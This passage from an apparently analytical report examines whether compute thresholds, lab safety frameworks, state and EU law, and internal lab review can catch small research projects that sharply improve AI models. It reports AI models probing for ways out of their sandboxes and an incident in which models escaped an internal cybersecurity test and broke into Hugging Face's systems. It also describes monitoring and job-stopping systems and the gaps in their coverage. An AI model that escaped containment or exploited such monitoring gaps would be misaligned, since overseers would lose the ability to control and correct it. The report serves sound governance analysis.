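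Their explanation is that some methods help more in larger training runs. They measure a method's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 10, the gain is ten. Earlier studies usually treated this gain as fixed for each method. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the size of the run, and compared Transformers with LSTMs, a leading type of recurrent network before 2017.

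They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and tuned them the same way. The part of a model's error that training can remove falls roughly as a×C^(−α), where C is compute and α is the rate of improvement. The Transformer's α was larger, so its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, whereas it would stay constant if the two rates were equal. Setting the two formulas equal gives an advantage proportional to C^(1−α₁/α₂), where α₁ is the LSTM's rate and α₂ is the Transformer's.

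The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times, and extrapolating to 2023's level of 1.3×10^22 FLOP gives 352 times. A later correction to how developers balance a model's size against its training data adds a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes add a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of roughly 3,360 times by 2023. The gains from the Transformer and the later correction both depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically.

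The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments, and over that range a small error in α changes the figure a lot. A well-tuned LSTM might also do better than the curves suggest, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The finding that the gap widens with scale is more reliable than any particular number.

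Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations in a similar way, into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" advances. From the results in the Transformer paper itself, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, far more than for any other method they reviewed. They then added various methods to two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and measured how much each method sped up training:

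| Method | Their classification | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

A gain below one means the method made training less efficient. Sparse attention, in which each word attends to only some of the others, nearly doubled the compute that the smaller model needed but made almost no difference in the larger one. This fits the paper's theory, but neither dependent method helped at either size, and the gains from the "independent" methods shrank as the model grew. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The experiments do show that a small test can underestimate or overestimate how much a method would help a large model.

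Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because he measured the compute needed to demonstrate a method and they measured how much a method was worth once developers had more compute. The Transformer took little compute to demonstrate, and its inventors had good evidence from one machine, but it became much more valuable at scale. Other ideas might look useless on one machine, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognise a transformative method until they have committed a lot of compute to it. A safety reviewer who reads the results of a small experiment may not recognise it either.

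Their result also bears on how quickly thresholds go out of date. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years at the slow end, and in about seven months at the fast end. If much of that progress came from methods that help mainly in large runs, people with small clusters have gained far less than these rates imply. Small clusters would then take longer to become dangerous, and thresholds would stay useful for longer.

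### How much compute goes to experiments

Labs clearly think large tests are worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that experiments take most of a lab's compute spending because researchers often need a lot of compute to find out whether a method scales well. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, based on press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. About $4.5 billion of that went on work other than the final training runs of released models.

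At $2 an hour for an H100, which Epoch AI treats as the typical price, $4.5 billion would rent about 250,000 H100s for a year. Repeating the Transformer experiments would cost $56. A week-long test on 1,000 H100s would cost about $336,000, or one part in 13,000 of the $4.5 billion. An outsider who knew OpenAI's exact spending could not tell from that figure whether it had run either one.

The estimate is rough, partly because the investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Denain and Wu add that chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending.

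Spending also doesn't show how far a shortage of compute holds research back. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models experimental compute as the only input to better methods, partly to simplify the mathematics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves open whether experimental compute is a bottleneck. In its analysis, compute becomes one if it strongly complements the abilities of AI systems, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

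### The checkpoint argument

Someone who hopes that compute will reveal bottom-up projects in time can make the case in four steps:

1. New ideas start small.
2. They matter only at scale.
3. Scale needs chips that somebody else allocates.
4. The people who allocate the chips can see what they are for.

If all four are true, every important project passes a checkpoint before it can do harm, even if it began quietly. A lab could then leave its researchers alone until they asked for more chips.

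About half of Barnett's innovations started with little computing power, though this is becoming less common for pre-training methods. The exceptions don't weaken the argument, since a project that needs 500 chips on its first day reaches the checkpoint that day. For example, the published experiments on multi-head latent attention would have kept a single H100 busy for about 12 years, so whoever had the original idea needed a large share of DeepSeek's chips to produce that evidence.

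**Ideas matter only at scale.** There is good evidence for this in pre-training, where the most valuable known method became more valuable as training runs grew. A new design that exists only in a 50-million-parameter model isn't dangerous in itself.

A researcher working on post-training starts from finished weights, so she can test an idea on a large model without training one first. If the researcher with the self-correction idea ran reinforcement learning on 64 H100s for a week at a tenth of their peak speed, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for this kind of training, she would use about 4×10^21 FLOP, or 0.04 per cent of the EU threshold. Full-scale post-training can use much more. Epoch AI assumed that post-training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the underlying model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate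 that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, so a lab at the low end of Epoch AI's range would get a very large improvement from very little additional compute.

Some improvements require no training. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method that adds the word "Wait" to a model's output so that it keeps reasoning. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it produces, so testing this method on 1,000 problems with the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, would take about 8×10^18 FLOP if each answer ran to 10,000 tokens. That is a fifth of the compute for the Transformer experiments. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He adds that a model that becomes dangerous only when it reasons for an extremely long time might need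 a large, monitored cluster.

Training compute is also a less reliable guide to ability than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI broke its pattern of raising training compute about 100-fold with each generation, though Epoch expects growth to resume. A defender of thresholds can fairly reply that even improvements that need little compute must be applied to a strong model, and that such models have usually crossed the threshold. A regulator can then use the threshold to identify which models to worry about, but not to find out what an employee recently did to one of them.

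At some labs, researchers who want to scale up an idea need chips that somebody else allocates. This was true under Google's old credit system and is largely true at OpenAI now, but according to Liang Wenfeng, it was not true at DeepSeek in 2024.

It also depends on how much compute a researcher can use without asking. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In Barnett's trend, the compute needed for a typical innovation grows about 2.5-fold a year. If researchers' personal allowances grow in line with the budget, a typical project will use a slightly smaller share of an allowance each year, and researchers won't have to ask for more any sooner than they do now.

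**The people who allocate the chips can see what the chips are for.** Nobody could hide a run like Llama 3's from the company paying for it, and the engineers who keep such a run going know a great deal about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. When all the chips paused or started together, the data centre's power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts.

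A test on a few hundred chips attracts much less attention than a larger one, and a request for chips shows a project's size more reliably than its purpose. A researcher who is training a model to correct its own mistakes may honestly describe the project as a way to make models better at mathematics. The approver will judge whether it is likely to work and whether another project deserves the chips more, but no one has to ask what else a self-correcting model could do.

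The argument therefore holds for a new pre-training method at a lab that controls its chips centrally. Somebody with authority will almost certainly know about the method before the lab trains a frontier model with it. The argument fails for post-training that uses little compute and for methods that make a model reason for longer, because a lab can adopt these without the large-scale test.

### What each rule can detect

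Governments aren't present at the lab's checkpoint, so they have to rely on what they could learn from a compute threshold, a chip registry or cloud reporting. A chip registry records who holds which AI chips and where. Cloud reporting would require companies that rent out chips to tell a government about their largest customers or jobs.

| Stage | Compute threshold | Chip registry | Cloud reporting |
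|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small experiment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Large-scale test | The final training run of a very large model; rarely the tests before it | A new large cluster; nothing if the lab already has the chips | A very large job by a new customer; little about one project at a big lab |
| Internal deployment | That the model is above the threshold, if its training was | Nothing | At most, a rise in the lab's total use |
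| Public release | The same; not the methods inside the model | Nothing | At most, a rise in the lab's total use |

A threshold becomes useful at the very end of the large-scale test, when a lab trains the model it intends to use. If the developer gives notice as soon as it expects to cross the threshold, the regulator can learn about the model before training finishes. The regulator will learn the model's size, but perhaps nothing about the bottom-up project that improved it. Earlier tests may not count, even if they are large. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in a European Commission (2025) consultation paper, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping. Regulators also rely heavily on developers to declare their own runs, and the Joint Research Centre's collection discusses how hard it is to verify them.

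Registries and cloud reports are better suited to finding new developers than new ideas. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside frontier labs, so a government that watched only those labs would miss most of the chips. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window*, which makes a registry feasible. But a frontier lab's chips would already be registered, and the registry wouldn't change when an employee started an experiment on them. Cloud companies would also have difficulty detecting a new idea. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, so its suppliers could presumably see how much it used overall, but one researcher's project would have been a tiny part of that total.

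Outside the labs, small experiments are even harder to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of about eight H100s, and calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. This is one reason he and others have looked at ways to restrict and monitor the research itself. He also points out that confirming an idea at a larger scale requires more chips, which makes the work easier to detect.

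A government could lower the threshold to catch more of the large-scale tests. Seven of Barnett's 36 innovations would have exceeded a threshold of 10^23 FLOP if the law had counted all the experiments in a paper together. But a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3 can perform 10^23 operations in less than four and a half hours. If it ran such jobs back to back, the regulator would receive five or six reports a day from that cluster alone. Those reports would still not cover a researcher who improved a finished model on 64 chips.

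## What do safety commitments and laws require before a model is released?

Most safety rules for AI first apply when a company is about to release a model. Since 2025 the largest labs have extended their own rules to models that only staff use, and OpenAI has drafted rules that cover training. These rules still usually don't cover a researcher who tries a new method on a small model. California and the European Union impose some duties before release, but mainly for models above their compute thresholds, and EU law exempts most research.

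### What the labs have promised

Under most safety frameworks, a company describes what a dangerous model could do, tests its models for those abilities, and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, shows that most set capability thresholds of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, examined seven companies for the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

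Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

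The framework applies to a *deployment*, new or updated, that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. OpenAI gives four examples:

- a frontier model that it plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it
- a big change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights
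- an incremental update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large jump in capability

A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. The last example comes closest to a bottom-up project, because a researcher working alone could plausibly produce such a model. But OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. The exception therefore takes effect only if somebody notices that growth, and the researcher will probably notice first.

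When its framework covers a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a report for its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend safeguards, ask for deeper testing, or conclude that the model is below the threshold. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides, but it can only do so for models it knows about.

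Some clauses apply before release, during development or internal use. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model will pose severe risk before release, the company will choose a point during development to assess it. Before using a model with High cybersecurity abilities internally at large scale, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model misbehaving. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

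The self-improvement category measures how much a model speeds up research. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that AI makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time and sustains that pace for several months. A new training method found by an employee, such as one that halves the cost of training, does not trigger either threshold, even though it might affect the next model just as much.

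OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it because the Astra model had come close to that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. The restrictions OpenAI had placed on Astra in early August show that a capability threshold can affect research before release, but Astra was the company's next flagship and everyone with authority knew about it.

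OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models OpenAI uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets round the company's oversight. OpenAI promises to update its safety report on a model covered by EU law if further post-training materially changes what the model can do. That clause could apply to a cheap bottom-up improvement if OpenAI adds it to a model it already reports on.

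Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used to work much like the *Preparedness Framework*. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version set out capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and covers recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic's own safety goals, and a series of Risk Reports in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and how well it controls them.

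Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with an additional assessment when it releases a much more capable model. A fixed schedule makes bottom-up work easier to notice, because nobody has to decide that a project is important before an assessment happens. But if a researcher improves an internal tool the week after a report, colleagues could use it for months before the next report. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

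Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind has committed to detecting these levels "throughout the model lifecycle". When it published the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of them. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A tool that one researcher shares with five colleagues is not a large-scale deployment, but it can become one within days, as Claude Code did.

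The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the additional, tracked capability levels in the April version, but calls its governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The same is largely true of OpenAI, whose framework leaves the final decision to the company's own leaders.

The table compares the frameworks, together with OpenAI's guidelines for training, which came out in September.

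| Document | Version | What it regulates | What triggers an assessment | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Version 2, 15 April 2025; under revision in August 2026 | Deployments of models and agents | A plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold | Usually internal deployment; sooner if forecasts suggest severe risk |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | 28 May 2026 | Models covered by California or EU law | A planned release, some internal use, or a material change in a model | Usually internal deployment |
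| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Models, and the company's overall level of risk | A regular schedule, or a much more capable model | Internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Frontier models | Signs that a model is approaching a capability level | Usually internal deployment; testing can start in development |
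| OpenAI, training guidelines | 28 September 2026 | Reinforcement learning runs | Starting or continuing a frontier run | Large-scale test, or possibly a small experiment |

None of these documents regulates a research project. This is reasonable, because a company can test a model but can mostly just guess what a half-formed idea might lead to. However, a project can go through several experiments, and even a change of team, without the framework requiring anyone to look at it.

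### From release back to training

In January 2025, METR warned that models could be dangerous before release. Safety frameworks still concentrated on testing shortly before launch, and METR wanted labs to start testing and forecasting their models' capabilities earlier, during development.

In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published AI Behind Closed Doors, which covers the period between a model's training and its release. Apollo's main worry was that a lab would use its best model to do AI research. The model could help build a stronger successor, which would help build the next, while outsiders saw only the older models on sale. People might then lose control of a system they had barely examined, or a small group inside one company might gain enormous power unnoticed.

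Apollo proposed that labs decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what. A technical team would monitor how staff used it, and a separate oversight board would approve the rules. Companies would also share some information with governments. A rule about permitted uses could reveal a bottom-up project early, because a researcher would have to ask before giving an internal model new tools or wider access. The rule would do little to reveal a new training method that she tested on a small model of her own.

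The argument gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that internal use of a new long-running model had exposed failures its pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it had paused access. Earlier models had given up when they hit the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed-off computing environment they worked in, but the new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it.

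One of OpenAI's examples also involved a new training method. The company had asked the model to compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model produced "PowerCool", which reduces how much the weights are adjusted towards the end of training, and the result improved significantly. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, this counts as evidence about self-improvement because an AI system produced it. If an employee had invented the same method over a weekend, OpenAI would have had no deployment to assess until somebody wanted to use a model trained with it.

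That month, OpenAI's models also escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A check just before public release would not have covered that model.

Two months later, OpenAI published guidelines for training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argued that a team should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run in a structured way before the run continues. The ideal form of this documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in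 a particular setting. OpenAI wants to apply the idea to a training run, when nobody yet knows exactly what the system will be. It admits that it cannot match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The procedure requires the team to show how its training discourages misbehaviour, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on a Chinese financial news site. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the team must respond. The case goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem,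 such as a previously unknown security flaw, undermines the case.

For an unplanned project, the dissenting report may be the most useful part. A run's leaders might mention a colleague's new method in one line of a long technical description, but the dissenter has a reason to ask what it does. Whether the guidelines cover such a project depends largely on what OpenAI means by "frontier". If the word refers to the model, they would cover a researcher who starts from the company's best weights and trains them for a week on 64 chips, even though that uses too little compute for any compute rule to detect. If it refers to the size of the run, the researcher could finish her experiment before anyone had to write a safety case.

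卜 reported that OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice internally and expected to change them in the following weeks. They cover reinforcement learning, so a new pre-training method would not need a safety case of this kind until the lab applied reinforcement learning to the resulting model. OpenAI wrote the guidelines for itself, and no outside body decides whether an argument is good enough.

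On 18 November OpenAI set out a wider scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next phase. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Frontier models train without internet access inside several layers of isolation, and the company monitors everything they produce. OpenAI says it is stricter at this stage than after release partly because the models have not finished their safety training and take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. It also says researchers sometimes use far bigger set-ups than customers do, such as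 the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

Internal deployment begins when staff use a model for their ordinary work, outside the isolated research systems. The model may then have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests whether the model tries to bypass safety restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model behaves. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. The third phase adds public reports and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders.

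OpenAI's research phase combines the first three of the five stages: idea, small experiment and large-scale test. Under this scheme alone, a project can therefore grow from eight chips to 8,000 without a review, although the September guidelines might require a safety case along the way. The containment applies to every experiment on a frontier model, whoever started it and whatever its purpose, so it is an important protection against unsanctioned projects, even those nobody else knows about. It guards against a model that misbehaves, but it does not alert anyone when a researcher finds a method that other people could misuse.

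### California and New York

According to GovAI, the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws therefore share the frameworks' focus on models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

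Unlike many earlier proposals, the law directly covers a developer's internal use of its own models. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a frontier model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, so the state may learn about the dangers of models that have not been released.

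The summary is about risk, however, and California does not require companies to list research projects or new methods. The word "extensively" is also open to interpretation. A model that ten researchers use all day for experiments might be riskier than one that thousands of staff use to tidy up emails. Companies initially decide for themselves how to interpret the duty, and OpenAI describes its legal framework as covering internal use "in some cases".

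SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable, so it matters which promises the company puts there. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as meeting the baseline legal requirements, and uses its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that sometimes go further. The first defines a disaster as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the second starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Some of OpenAI's commitments about earlier stages are in the voluntary documents, where they would probably be harder to enforce under SB 53.

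Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A promising experiment does not count as a critical incident, even if it gives a model an alarming new ability.

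The law also protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The office-mate who has known for months about a colleague's self-correcting model is probably not one of them. California's general whistleblower law would still protect him if he reported what he reasonably believed to be illegal, but a new training method generally isn't illegal.

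New York's RAISE Act now resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to the California law, and large developers must comply from 1 January 2027. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than under SB 53, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

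The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the amended law in two ways. It would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the amended law relies on published frameworks and reporting. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute, so a fairly small model could have counted. Neither version would require a lab to report an experiment just because it used a new method.

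### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two research exclusions. One covers models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. A small experiment at a frontier lab will normally fit the second exclusion, even if the lab hopes to make money from it.

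The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce any "systemic risks", including those that arise during development. It must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

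The research exclusion seems to conflict with the duty to assess risks from development. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly reconcile the two by treating a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. A company that intends to sell the model should take account of risks from then on. Experiments that precede the run or never lead to a product are still not covered by the duty.

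The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. Between full assessments, they carry out lighter tests at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access.

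This flexibility could make the Code useful for catching bottom-up work. A lab could promise, for example, to run a light test whenever a new post-training method raised a model's score by more than a set amount. OpenAI's possible triggers are instead the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The release comes at the end of the process, and although the second trigger could occur at any time, it depends on someone having such a reason and passing it on.

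EU law is less clear than California's about models that never leave the company. According to the Act's introductory text, a developer's own model should not count as on the market if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exempts a secret model that a lab uses only to speed up its own research. The lab could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission for that model. A regulator might answer that the research was essential to the lab's next product, or that the model was an early version of one the lab planned to sell.

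### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not just machines that outperform people at everything. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

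Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams, so that part of the accord may change little for them. The auditors could matter more, because an outsider who can inspect a company's internal controls might ask how the safety team learns of new research. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules address that question directly. Whether auditors will have the access to check the answer depends on the standards due in January. No known rule in the accord requires a lab to report an experiment or wait for approval before starting one, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no automatic penalty.

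### One small model under every set of rules

Suppose the researcher with the self-correction idea takes a small model, with 8 billion weights, that her lab has already trained on 3 trillion tokens. Training it took about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. She applies her new method for a week on 16 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed, which adds about 10^21 FLOP, or less than 1 per cent. By the end of the week, the small model finds security flaws in software about as well as the lab's flagship.

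Her model is about 70 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 700 times below California's. It would also have fallen outside New York's earlier text on distilled models, because even if she had distilled a new model of the same size from the flagship, the training would have cost around $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour, far less than $5 million.

The table gives the first duty that would apply to her model if her lab were subject to each set of rules.

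| Rules | First duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Test the model, because its abilities have jumped unexpectedly | Before internal deployment or release; during development if it may be Critical |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Write a safety case, but only if this is a "frontier" run | Before the small experiment, or not until a larger run |
| OpenAI's three phases | Pass a safety review; containment applies sooner if this is a frontier model | Before internal deployment |
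| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Assess the model if it adds significantly to the company's overall risk | Internal deployment or public release |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Test the model if it counts as frontier or shows signs of reaching a capability level | During development if staff recognise the signs; otherwise before release |
| SB 53 | None for this model | Later, if the lab uses the method in a frontier model |
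| RAISE Act | None for this model | The same, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Write technical documentation and meet copyright rules | Public release |
| White House accord | None specific to this model | Standards for internal controls due 31 January 2027 |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, 10^23 FLOP is a sign that a text-generating model is general-purpose, so her model would probably qualify once it went on the market. The ordinary duties for such models cover documentation and copyright, but not tests for dangerous abilities. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its abilities or number of users, but it would have to know about the model first.

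The lab's own rules would apply sooner than any of the laws, but most of those rules would apply only if somebody realised how capable the model had become. The researcher herself might not realise it. She set out to make a model better at catching its own mistakes, and if she tested it only on mathematics, she would see its score rise and have no particular reason to test it on software.

Her method would come under much stronger rules if the lab used it on the flagship and that model was already above 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, the lab would have to review the risks before using the new version extensively in-house, and publish a report by the time it released a substantially modified model. EU rules could require it to update its safety report. These duties would apply even if the change had taken only a few chips and a few days, because both laws apply to the resulting model. But the lab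 would already have decided to adopt the method by then, and the regulator might read about a more capable model without learning that the improvement began as one researcher's experiment.

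## What can a lab's internal review see and stop?

A lab can review research that no law or safety framework covers, because it controls the chips, employs the researchers and decides what to release. Its staff might examine a project when it runs on the company's computers, or when someone wants to publish the result or turn it into a product. Most of what the public knows about these reviews comes from OpenAI and Google, often because a review failed or caused a dispute.

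### Which research jobs a lab monitors

To train or test a model, a researcher sends the lab's computing cluster a *job*, which is a program and a request for chips to run it on. The cluster has a record of every job it runs, so the lab normally knows the job exists. But the record may show little more than the job's name, its owner and the number of chips, and perhaps nobody is checking what the model does while the job runs.

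Until summer 2026, OpenAI monitored only some of this work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on models that staff were already using and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every other job in which a model used tools, such as a command line, during training or *inference* (running a model to produce output). If a researcher had given a strong model tools for a private experiment, the model's actions would quite possibly have gone unmonitored.

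OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it has monitored every use with tools since 7 August. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

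OpenAI's safety monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute that is.

A job has to meet several conditions before the general rule applies, so some research can fall outside it. OpenAI's rule would cover the researcher with the self-correction idea if she trained the flagship to repair its own code using a command line, but not if she trained it on mathematics problems without tools, using a program to check the final answers. Her small model starts far below Sol's level, and the rule would apply after its jump in ability only if someone had noticed the jump.

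The monitors also look for misbehaviour, so they may never flag a model that has become alarmingly good at the task the researcher gave it.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that comes closer to a register of research. The system connects "every research inference workload", including the outputs that models generate during reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the job's output ends within 35 seconds. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that the monitoring models can pause a risky job directly. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which then refuses the job's next request for output. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests by default. This default covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI was still extending it to other research in November.

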